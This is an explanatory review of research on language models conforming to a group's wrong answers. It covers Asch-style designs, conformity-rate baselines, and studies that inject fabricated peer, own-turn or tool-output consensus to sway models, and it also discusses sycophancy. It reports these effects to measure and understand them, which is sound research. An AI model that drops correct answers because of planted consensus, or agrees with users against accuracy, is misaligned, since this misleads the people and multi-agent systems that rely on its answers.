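# Conformity to group answers in language models: measurement, internal mechanism and control by steering

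## What is conformity in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, called the prompt. Prompts often include answers that other people or models have already given to the question being asked. Conformity here means choosing an answer, or switching to it, because the prompt shows others giving it. The term describes only behaviour and does not imply that the model has anything like a motive.

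In a typical test, an experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question about the oldest college in Cambridge, with Peterhouse as option A and King's College as option B, and the model correctly answers A. The experimenter then asks the same question in a fresh session, adding three lines in which Participants 1, 2 and 3 each choose B without giving a reason. The model now answers B. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with an open-ended version of this question, in which the model's answer changes from Peterhouse to King's College after the other speakers name King's. The other participants, human or AI, are the model's peers. In most of this research, the experimenter invents the peers and writes their answers.

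Conformity matters in practice in systems where several models read one another's answers before giving their own. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) points out that one confident but wrong model can then lead a whole group away from a correct answer.

### Asch's line experiments

The design comes almost unchanged from social psychology. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, sat seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them one card with a single vertical line and another with three. Each student in turn said aloud which of the three lines matched the first in length. All but one were accomplices. The real subject sat second from last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all named the same wrong line,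 which differed from the correct length by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They answered correctly on the other six rounds to stay credible.

Thirty-seven students judged the same lines without hearing anyone else, and their error rate was 0.7 per cent. Among the 123 subjects who faced a unanimous wrong majority, it was 36.8 per cent, so nearly two thirds of their answers were still right. Subjects varied widely. Twenty-nine never yielded and six yielded on all twelve rounds, which means that about 95 per cent contradicted the majority at least once. Popular accounts tend to leave out this resistance. The Psychologist describes a review of 20 textbooks, only one of which reported the share of answers that defied the group.

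Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, varied the size of the majority. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. The error rate then levelled off, staying between 31 and 37 per cent for majorities of four to fifteen, with the largest group at the bottom of that range.

An ally made far more difference than extra opponents did. When one other person gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors to 9 per cent, so part of the effect came from breaking the unanimity rather than from hearing the correct answer. But if the ally joined the majority after six rounds, the subject's errors rose to about the same level as with a unanimous group.

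### Informational and normative influence

Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took their disagreement for a defect in themselves and tried to hide it.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two kinds of social influence, in terms the field still uses. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", since the others may know better. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", which in practice means wanting acceptance or fearing ridicule.

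To separate the two, they reran Asch's task with 101 students and varied how exposed each subject was. Each subject went through 24 rounds in which the group's answers were rigged. Subjects who sat face to face with three accomplices averaged 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by button averaged 5.92. A third set also sat behind partitions but believed that they belonged to a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors, although every error hurt the team's chances, and seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted the errors that remained under anonymity as mostly informational. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since by their own account many subjects had not grasped that nobody could identify them.

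Human subjects who wrote down their own judgment before hearing the others made very few socially influenced errors, an average of 1.67 when face to face. This matters for testing models because some experiments leave the model's first answer visible in the second prompt and others start afresh, so they may not measure quite the same thing.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, apply the distinction between informational and normative influence to a fill-in-the-blank task. They call the influence informational when the group names a word that the model already produces fairly often on its own, and closer to normative when the group names a word that the model never produced in 100 tries. They use these terms to label the two settings and do not imply that a model experiences social pressure. The labels are loose,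 because a model could take the group's word as information in the second setting too.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) follows the original logic more closely by changing what is at stake in the vote while keeping the question the same. Attaching the voter's name raised conformity in four of six models, and announcing an evaluation raised it in five. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) explains why a model's reason for conforming could matter when models interact. Other models can influence it by rewarding or punishing dissent only if it conforms to gain acceptance. A rise under a named vote shows that models respond to cues that go with social approval among people, but this kind of test cannot establish that models want approval.

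### The conformity rate and its baselines

Asch needed separate people for his control group, since nobody can unhear a majority. A model carries nothing over from one fresh session to the next, so an experimenter can put the same question to the same model with and without the group. For question $i$, let $t_i$ be the correct answer, $w_i$ the wrong answer that the peers give, $a_i$ the model's answer alone and $b_i$ its answer after seeing the peers. Then

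$$\text{conformity rate} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } a_i = t_i \text{ and } b_i = w_i}{\text{number of questions with } a_i = t_i}$$

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) similarly defines conformity as a model switching from the answer it gives alone to the specific wrong answer the group endorses.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions alone and gets 150 right. The experimenter then asks those 150 questions again in two ways, once with a simple request to reconsider and once with a group that unanimously gives a wrong answer.

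| Second answer, on the 150 questions answered correctly alone | Plain repeat | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct | 135 | 105 |
| The group's wrong letter | 5 | 36 |
| Some other wrong letter | 10 | 9 |

The conformity rate is 36/150, or 24 per cent. However, five answers in the other column moved to the same letter with no group present. After subtracting these, the added text accounts for at most 31 switches, or about 21 percentage points.

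Hu and Qu (2026) observed such drift in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. When they asked six models to double-check their answers without hinting at an alternative, the models abandoned 10.3 per cent of their correct answers. With six lines of neutral reminders, the figure rose to 19.7 per cent. A stricter control asserts the wrong answer without naming a speaker, and the rate at which a model changes its answer under that control is called the speaker-free floor. Hussain and Nielbo ran no content-free control and instead base their argument on which answers the models switched to. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 84 per cent of the changed answers went to the option the peers had named, compared with the third expected if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

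The solo round shows which questions the model gets wrong without the group's influence. In the invented example, the model misses 50 questions alone, and on 20 of those it may happen to choose the same wrong letter that the group will name. Without the solo round, an experimenter would count those 20 answers as conformity.

A model can answer correctly on its own without knowing the answer, because random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses make up roughly 12 per cent of correct answers on MMLU and as many as 57 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Guesses change easily when the model sees the group's answers, so they inflate the measured conformity rate.

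Published figures also differ in what they count. Hu and Qu report a harmful revision rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that change to any wrong answer. In the table above, that is 45/150, or 30 per cent. Zhu and colleagues use the number of correctly answered questions as the denominator for factual questions, but the number of all questions for opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou put each question to a model 100 times and report the change in how often it picks the group's word. A model that picks the word 10 times alone and 45 times with the group has shifted by 35 percentage points, whether or not its most frequent answer has changed.

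### Sycophancy, updating and obedience

Conformity differs from sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. A model is sycophantic if it drops the correct answer A because the user writes "I think it's B". It is conforming if the user has expressed no view and it drops A because three other participants say B. The two may well share causes, but a test of one does not necessarily test the other.

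Justified updating is harder to distinguish from conformity, because following a group can be the right thing to do. Suppose a model's own evidence makes A 80 per cent likely and B 20 per cent, so the odds are 4 to 1 for A. Three peers say B, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and each worked independently. Each report multiplies the odds for B by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and all three together multiply them by 12.7. The odds are now about 3.2 to 1 for B, a probability of 76 per cent, and a careful reasoner would switch. If the three peers had copied from one source, their reports would multiply the odds by 2.3 only once. B's probability would then be 37 per cent, and the reasoner should keep A.

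A standard conformity prompt doesn't specify how reliable or independent the peers are. The experimenter knows the peers are wrong because they were set up to be, but the model has only the text. A high conformity rate therefore shows that the model is vulnerable to wrong groups, but not that it weighs evidence badly. Hussain and Nielbo test models against both wrong and right groups. They measure resistance, the share of correct solo answers that a model keeps when a unanimous group is wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong solo answers that it corrects when a unanimous group is right. A model that never changes its answer has perfect resistance and zero receptivity, but trials with only wrong peers would not distinguish it from a model with good judgment.

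Obedience means doing what an instruction demands. If the prompt orders the model to report the majority's choice, a model that gives that choice is obeying. Experimenters therefore ask for the best answer and include the peers' choices only as background. Some ambiguity remains, because the prompt that Zhu and colleagues use begins by casting the model as a participant in an experiment, and a model trained to follow instructions might agree with the group as part of that role.

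### The machinery inside

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In the usual design, the transformer, no layer replaces the vector at a token's position. Each one reads it and adds something to it:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

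Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At every position, attention assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and brings over a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain. When three peers have said B, their letter can reach the final position, where the model produces its own answer, only through attention.

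At that final position, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one. Hu and Qu do this before and after inserting the peers' lines. They also use the first reading to pick the model's second most probable answer as the wrong answer that the peers will support. If the probability of A falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the model still answers A, so a count of switched answers would miss the change.

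Most models exist in two versions. A base model was trained only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. An instruction-tuned model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Either kind of training could lead to conformity. After three lines ending in B, a fourth such line is a likely continuation of the text, whatever the question was. Training on raters' preferences could plausibly teach a habit of agreeing. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested both versions of four models.

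Reading or altering the residual stream requires access to the model's parameters, or weights. Developers of open-weight models publish these for download, but companies that keep their weights private usually sell access only to the output. They often withhold even the answer probabilities, so Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had to estimate them by asking each question 100 times. Outside researchers can study conformity in these closed models only through what the models write.

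## How often do models adopt a group's wrong answer?

How often models adopt a group's wrong answer depends heavily on the model and the question. Hussain and Nielbo gave 23 open-weight models the same exam, with the same four peers giving wrong answers. The models switched from their correct answers to the group's wrong ones between 1.8 and 83.7 per cent of the time, with an average of 22.8 per cent. On a harder exam, the same models averaged 54.8 per cent. Soffer and colleagues used a different script and mostly smaller models, and measured 13.3 per cent. Experimenters can now explain much of this variation, but not all of it.

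### The first measurements

In October 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested four models of seven to nine billion parameters, with one to nine peers answering before the model. In Llama-3-8B, conformity rose with the number of peers on both factual and opinion questions. When each peer instead gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, so that there was no majority to join, adding peers made little difference to the model's accuracy, which suggests that more answers do little harm unless they agree.

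Their main finding was that models were more likely to conform when they were less certain of their own answers. For each model, they separated the questions on which it never conformed, however large the group, from those on which it conformed at least once, and compared the probabilities the model had given its answers when alone. Models had been more confident on the questions where they never conformed, and the difference was significant for every model (p < 0.001). Llama-3-8B also tended to conform less in subjects where it was more accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU. This is roughly what sensible updating would produce, since a model with weak evidence of its own has more reason to follow others.

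The peers' tone also affected conformity. Models conformed more when peers said "I think it is Kings" than when they gave only the word "Kings", and a confident tone consistently raised conformity. Hesitant peers had less influence on Llama and Gemma but more on Mistral and Qwen, which may have been reacting to the more conversational wording and ignoring what it implied about the peers' reliability.

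*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) added a history of interaction between the model and its peers. Its benchmark, BenchForm, tests a model on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, each under five protocols, four of which include six peers.

| Protocol | Earlier rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | No peers |
| Correct Guidance | None | Peers give the correct answer |
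| Wrong Guidance | None | Peers give a wrong answer |
| Trust | Peers answer correctly | Peers give a wrong answer |
| Doubt | Peers answer wrongly | Peers give the correct answer |

They report two measures. Their conformity rate, like Hu and Qu's harmful revision rate, counts a change to any wrong answer, whether or not a peer named it. The independence rate is the share of correct solo answers that survive both Trust and Doubt. If $R$, $T$ and $D$ are the sets of questions that a model answers correctly under Raw, Trust and Doubt,

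$$\text{independence rate} = \frac{|T \cap D \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Across the largest models in five series, the conformity rate averaged 23.5 per cent under Wrong Guidance, 31.3 per cent under Trust and 47.2 per cent under Doubt. The peers' good record under Trust did not always make them more persuasive. Llama-3-70B's rate rose from 14.7 per cent under Wrong Guidance to 44.4 per cent under Trust, but Gemma-2-27B's fell from 39.7 to 28.4 per cent.

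The Doubt figure measures something closer to contrariness than to conformity, because the peers in its final round are right. A model that ignored them would keep its own correct answer. A model counts as conforming only if it abandons an answer that it would have given alone and that all its peers have just endorsed. The independence rate therefore mixes two different tendencies. Weng and colleagues found that independence rose with size in the Qwen2 series, from 19.6 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 57.6 per cent at 72 billion.

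### How many peers, and how they put it

Hussain and Nielbo's comparison of August 2026 is much larger, covering 23 models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. It used three question sets: MMLU; GPQA, which has hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts and offers no options. On the multiple-choice sets, almost all the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table shows the average percentage of correct solo answers that models switched to the peers' answer.

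| What the peers say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, each with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Much of a group's influence on a language model comes with the first mention of the wrong answer. One peer has about half the effect of four peers on MMLU, and more than half on the other two sets. Among Asch's students, by contrast, a single opponent had only about a ninth of the effect of three.

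Peers who said they were certain were less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models on every question set, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. The two teams used different models and different sentences, and Hussain and Nielbo tried only one wording per condition, so particular phrases may explain the conflict. They interpret the effect of the one-line reason as a sign that models treat reasons as evidence. That is a generous reading, because the reason said only that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". Adding the reason raised conformity on MMLU by an average of 2.1 points, and in only 14 of the 23 models.

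Four models also raise the average. Each switched away from more than 56 per cent of its correct MMLU answers, while the other 19 averaged about 14 per cent. The median across all models was 18.8 per cent.

To limit the effect of lucky guesses, Hussain and Nielbo counted only the correct answers that models had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave a wrong answer, models still changed 14.7 per cent of these answers on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. The filter excludes weakly held knowledge as well as lucky guesses, so these figures probably understate how often models abandon correct answers that were not guesses.

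### Difficulty, size and reasoning

Accuracy predicts conformity fairly well. Among the 23 models, those that scored higher on MMLU when answering alone conformed less (r = −0.64). Across the exam's 57 subjects, the correlation was stronger (r = −0.92). On SimpleQA, where a model can only recall the answer, models conformed on 77.5 per cent of questions whose answer was a number and 59.8 per cent of those whose answer was a person.

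Model size adds little to the prediction of conformity once accuracy is taken into account. Hussain and Nielbo found no correlation between conformity on MMLU and the number of parameters a model uses for each token (r = 0.01). Soffer and colleagues reached a similar but less certain result in September 2026. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, always after seven peers had named the same wrong letter without explanation. Larger models solved far more of the questions alone (rank correlation 0.95). They also tended to conform less (−0.47), but this was not statistically significant, and 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Within a single series such as Qwen2, size and competence grow together, which may be why Weng and colleagues saw such a clear trend.

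One of the nine tasks was Asch's own, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Models with up to 4 billion parameters matched the lines correctly only 48 per cent of the time when answering alone, compared with 96 per cent for models with 27 billion or more. Five of the 12 models conformed more often on this task than Asch's subjects had, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The comparison with Asch is misleading for these five models, because his subjects could easily see the right answer.

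Average conformity fell by about half, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, when Soffer and colleagues told the same models to explain their reasoning before giving an answer letter. The models, questions and peers stayed the same, so the instruction must account for the drop.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also found reasoning models less open to influence, using a very different experiment. It recreated the Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose unfamiliar songs while seeing how often others had downloaded them. In the new version, 13 language models each played thousands of people with different backgrounds and tastes. Each simulated person saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, participants chose independently. In others, they saw a running count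 of earlier recommendations. The majority was not scripted, so any herding had to develop from the models' own early choices.

There is no correct song, so this design yields no conformity rate. Hashemi and colleagues instead measured how far the final shares of recommendations, $p(i)$ for song $i$, departed from the shares $q(i)$ in the independent population:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

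Divergence is zero when the counts change nothing. When the counts were visible but the titles appeared in random order, models without built-in reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models. The ratio was 3.2 when the most popular titles also came first. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people when the order was random and four times as far when the titles were ranked by popularity.

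The human comparison is only a rough guide, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge, because people in 2006 listened to music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics. The gap between models also cannot be attributed entirely to reasoning, because herding declined as models' general capability scores rose, and models designed to reason tend to be more capable. The before-and-after comparison by Soffer and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

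### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues designed their study mainly to test whether it matters who the peers are. They used one added sentence in the prompt to assign the model to a group, and labelled each peer as a member of that group or another. Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3% when all seven peers were wrong.

| Division | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
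|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The meaningless colour labels had the largest effect. A model labelled Blue adopted a wrong answer about four times as often when it came from seven Blue peers as when it came from seven Green ones. Most of the difference arose because models followed outsiders less often than unlabelled peers. They followed their own group only about three percentage points more often, and the evidence for this increase is weak (p = 0.04 for the colours, uncorrected for the many comparisons made). Human majorities were the exception among outsiders, since models followed them about as often as unlabelled majorities, possibly because models interpret an unlabelled "participant" as a person.

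Labels also affected conformity when one of the seven peers gave the correct answer. If that peer came from the other group, conformity to the model's own group rose to 21.4 per cent, averaged over the three divisions. The rate was higher still, at 35.8 per cent, when the prompt described the model and the six wrong peers as safety-certified and the correct peer as uncertified. None of these labels gave any information about the question. With step-by-step reasoning, most of the group effects shrank to one or two percentage points.

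### How plausible the wrong answer is

All the models in these multiple-choice experiments except GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 have downloadable weights, and many are small. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Their fill-in-the-blank task used only ten sentences, but they asked each question 100 times without a group and 100 times with each of four group sizes.

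They first collected the words that each model wrote in the blank unprompted. They then offered the model two words and had all the other participants name the one it picked less often. This word was either another of the model's unprompted words or a word it had never written, whose meaning was close to, somewhat similar to or far from that of its favourite.

One sentence says that stories of a certain kind of view at the summit motivated some hikers. When choosing a word to describe the view, GPT-6 Sol picked "breathtaking" over "spectacular" in all 100 trials. It picked "spectacular" in 9 trials after one participant had said that word, and in 99 after two had. When ten participants said "obstructed", it never switched to that word.

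The averages show the same pattern. With ten participants, the share of trials in which a model chose the group's word rose by 49 percentage points when the word was one of the model's own alternatives. The rise was 30 points for a word close in meaning that the model had not written, 24 for a somewhat similar word and zero for a distant one. Going from five participants to ten changed these averages by less than 3 points. For GPT-6 Sol, ten participants had less effect than five for every kind of word that influenced it at all.

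These percentages are weak evidence about errors, because a model that switches to "spectacular" has still given a good answer. The distant words are closest to Asch's wrong lines, since they usually spoil the sense of the sentence, and the frontier models resisted them. Ten easy sentences cannot show whether the models would also resist a wrong answer to a difficult factual question, where it can look as good as the right one. Still, the findings fit what Zhu and colleagues saw in much smaller models, that a group most easily moves a model towards an answer the model already finds plausible.

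### Where the peers' words appear

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user, the model itself or an outside tool. Peers' answers can appear in any of these types of turn. Most experimenters keep the type fixed, but *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) varied it. Software that connects several models also has to use one of these types for peers' answers, and its designer may give the choice little thought.

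They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. They selected 400 humanities questions from MMLU for which the model gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8 when it saw no other models' arguments. For each question, they chose one wrong answer and had three other models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each write two or three persuasive sentences for it. In the basic version, the user's turn presents all three arguments under the models' names, then states that all three agree. Another version presents the arguments as Llama's own earlier turns, and a third presents them as the output of a tool. The prompt then ends with "The correct answer is (" so that the model continues with a letter.

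The consensus test added a fourth peer and varied how many of the four argued for the wrong answer. When the peers appeared in the user's turn, the conformity rate was 12.75 per cent with three wrong peers and one right one, and 80.25 per cent with four wrong peers. When the same kind of material appeared as the model's own turns, the rate with three wrong peers was 60.25 per cent, which is 47.5 percentage points higher, and the rate with four was 97.5 per cent. With the peers split two against two, the rate in the model's own turns was only 6.5 per cent.

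Larger groups showed the same contrast. With six peers in the user's turn, the conformity rate was 78 per cent when all six were wrong and 20 per cent when one was correct. In the model's own turns, the proportion of wrong peers seemed to matter more than their number. When half the peers were wrong, the rate was 6.5 per cent with either four or six peers.

Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the model accepts text from its own turns on less evidence. This is plausible, because an assistant that contradicts itself from one turn to the next would be of little use. But the own-turn version changes more than the markers, since it also breaks up the arguments with short remarks from the user. Each argument still begins with another model's name. Other models showed a role effect too. When three peers all argued for the wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 8.3 per cent in the user's turn to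 43.2 in its own turns, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 15.2 to 49.1.

These rates call for some caution because they measure the model's internal state, not the letter it prints. An appendix defines the measure, called yield, using the state at layer 25 of 32. The researchers found the average state for each correct letter when the model answers alone. A question counts as yielding if the state under pressure is closer to the average for the wrong letter than to the average for the right one. With only two options, a state that carried no information about the answer would be closer to the wrong average about half the time. Something like this happened when the researchers applied the measure at a position in the text for which they had not calibrated it. All 16 versions of the prompt then scored between 43 and 49 per cent, including versions that had differed by almost 90 points.

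They recalibrated the measure and repeated the user-turn test without the forced prefix. The rate with three wrong peers rose from 12.75 to 36.25 per cent, while the rate with four fell from 80.25 to 68. The rate still jumps at unanimity, but by 31.75 points instead of 67.5. They did not report the same test on the model's own turns, so the size of the 47.5-point gap without the prefix is unknown. The recalibrated measure is also sensitive to the questions it is based on. When they used 2,000 questions instead of 400, it classed 38.5 per cent of cases as yielding even though all four peers had given the correct answer.

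No other large comparison shows such a sharp threshold. In Hussain and Nielbo's data, one correct answer among four lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent. In Soffer and colleagues' data, one correct answer among seven made no difference on average. The abrupt jump may be specific to this model and script.

### One model, many rates

Several of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its published conformity rates range from about 10 to almost 100 per cent, depending on the experiment.

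| Source | Peers' answers | What counts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three weak arguments, no names, no statement of agreement | Internal state nearer the wrong letter | 10.25 |
| Soffer and colleagues | Seven bare letters | The group's wrong letter | at most 16.9 |
| Weng and colleagues, Wrong Guidance | Six wrong answers | Any wrong answer | 35.3 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three strong arguments in the user's turn, with names and a statement of agreement | Internal state nearer the wrong letter | 75.75 |
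| Weng and colleagues, Doubt | Six correct answers, after earlier wrong ones | Any wrong answer | 91.2 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three strong arguments in the model's own turns | Internal state nearer the wrong letter | 97.75 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three weak arguments as tool output | Internal state nearer the wrong letter | 99.75 |

The 91.2 per cent figure does not belong in this comparison because it is how often the model answered wrongly when its peers were right. Excluding it barely narrows the range, since Kumarappan and Mujoo's figures for the same model and the same 400 questions span nearly all of it.

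Wording explains much of that span. Three strong arguments with no names attached gave 35.75 per cent, and adding a final sentence saying that all three perspectives agree raised this to 81 per cent. The quality of the arguments matters in the user's turn, where weak ones from named peers gave 30.25 per cent and strong ones 75.75, but it hardly matters in a tool's output. According to an AI judge, about one in six of the strong arguments accidentally supported the correct answer. When Kumarappan and Mujoo dropped every question with such an argument, the figure for strong arguments from named peers rose from 75.75 to 85.23 per cent.

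The choice of questions has the opposite effect. Weng and colleagues used reasoning problems and Soffer and colleagues used a mixture of nine tasks, and both accepted any question the model had answered correctly alone, including lucky guesses. Kumarappan and Mujoo kept only questions on which the model was already confident. That should have made the model harder to sway, yet their unanimous groups produced some of the highest rates in the table. The persuasive text, the statement of agreement and the placement in the conversation evidently had more effect than the stricter filter, unless the internal measure inflates the figures. Removing the forced prefix also raised one rate and lowered another, so no simple correction would make the studies comparable.

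### What a single rate can mean

A conformity rate describes how one model behaves on one set of questions with one script. The most informative comparisons are therefore within a single experiment, such as the fall from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent when the model used reasoning and nothing else changed.

Rankings of models by conformity carry over to new questions better than the rates do, but they still depend on the kind of question. The 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested ranked in nearly the same order on MMLU and GPQA (rank correlation 0.97), but the order on SimpleQA was noticeably different (0.74 against MMLU). Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up the smallest share of its correct answers on both MMLU and GPQA, losing 1.8 per cent on MMLU, but it gave up 63 per cent on SimpleQA.

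Even when models take the same exam, their conformity rates cover different questions. Each rate counts only the questions that the model answered correctly alone, so a stronger model's rate includes harder questions that a weaker model got wrong. This probably makes strong models look somewhat more conformist than they would on a shared set. Kumarappan and Mujoo avoided the problem in one comparison by using only questions that both models had answered correctly.

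The 22.8 per cent average combines answers that usually withstand contradiction with others that almost any contradiction would change, so it does not give the chance that any particular answer will be overturned. Four peers overturned 14.7 per cent of the MMLU answers that had survived one wrong peer, but 73.4 per cent of those that had not.

The conformity rate also does not show how many errors a group of models would make in practice. Suppose a model answers 75 per cent of questions correctly alone, and its peers are unanimously wrong on one in ten of those. At a conformity rate of 22.8 per cent, it would lose about 1.7 correct answers in every hundred questions (0.75 × 0.10 × 0.228), and it might gain more than that from peers who were right. The real loss would probably be larger, because peers tend to be wrong together on hard questions, and models give way most easily on those.

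## Is it the group that moves the model, or the repeated answer?

A standard conformity prompt attributes the same wrong answer to several other participants. If three lines read "Participant 1: B", "Participant 2: B" and "Participant 3: B", the model may be responding to the participants or merely to the repetition of B. Adding participants does not distinguish these explanations, because each one adds another B. In July 2026, Hu and Qu separated the two effects by keeping the wrong answer and deleting the participants.

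### The same answer without a speaker

The experimenters tested six open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, covering science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and logical reasoning. In each trial, they measured the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. They then showed the model its own answer, followed by six lines asserting the wrong option it had found most plausible, and asked the question again to see how the probabilities changed.

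Nothing in this procedure is random, so any difference between the two readings comes from the text added between them. The experimenters varied only the source of the six lines. In the version without a speaker, "The answer is B" appears six times under a neutral heading, which describes the lines as text that appeared before the final answer. Other versions attribute the lines to numbered persons, to named people who chat and hedge, or to a panel of expert professors.

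| Text between the two readings | Harmful revision (%) |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| Six wrong answers, no speaker | 66.5 |
| Six wrong answers, "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4 |
| Six wrong answers, named people | 66.8 |
| Six wrong answers, expert panel | 79.4 |

The baseline rate without speakers is therefore 66.5 per cent. Numbering the speakers lowered the rate, naming them left it almost unchanged, and only the expert panel clearly raised it. The models were also confident in their new answers. Before a harmful change, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90, and afterwards they gave the wrong answer an average of 0.92.

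Several controls rule out simple explanations for the floor. When the six lines asserted a nonexistent option, such as E on a question with options A to D, the rate fell to 15.2 per cent, so the models were not reacting to just any text in the form of an answer. The rate was 65.9 per cent when each line was worded differently, so exact repetition was not necessary. It was 60.7 per cent when the wrong option was chosen at random instead of being the one the model found most plausible.

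Hu and Qu also hid the options from two of the models and had them answer in their own words. Without a speaker, these models abandoned 75.4 per cent of their correct answers, a higher rate than in the main result. However, they also abandoned about 49 per cent when simply asked again, so the difference was only 26.5 points. The effect remains without answer letters, but it is less than half as large as in the main comparison.

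### Working the subtraction

Harmful revision rises from 10.3 per cent with a plain re-ask to 79.4 per cent with an expert panel, an increase of 69.1 points. With no speaker, the rate is already 66.5 per cent, 56.2 points above the plain re-ask, and the panel adds the remaining 12.9 points. These figures do not support the conclusion that 81 per cent of conformity comes from the text and 19 per cent from the social setting.

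The two totals may cover different questions. If every answer the model abandons without a speaker is also one it abandons with the panel, the panel is needed for 12.9 per cent of the questions. If the two sets overlap as little as the totals allow, 33.5 per cent change only with the panel. Qwen2.5-7B already abandoned 91.8 per cent of its correct answers without a speaker, so the experts could add at most 8.2 points. A full accounting would need a panel of experts who are present but give no answer, which Hu and Qu did not include.

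With "Person" labels, the subtraction gives the speakers a negative share, because the labelled lines were on average 9.1 points less effective than the bare ones. The results differed between models.

| Model | No speaker | "Person" labels | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0 | 48.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 77.8 | 98.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1 | 42.6 | 63.7 |
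| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3 | 61.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 60.9 | 95.4 |

The floor was large in all six models, but the effect of adding speakers varied. Numbered speakers made the wrong answer more persuasive to Llama and Gemma and less persuasive to the other four, three of which belong to the same family. The expert panel added almost 30 points to the floor for Llama and 1.6 for the smallest Qwen model.

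### An unattributed answer as evidence

Removing the speaker still leaves some reason to believe the text. In a prompt that gives no cause for suspicion, the line "The answer is B" looks much like an answer key or a search result. It is not necessarily unreasonable for a model to treat the line as information, even though it is false.

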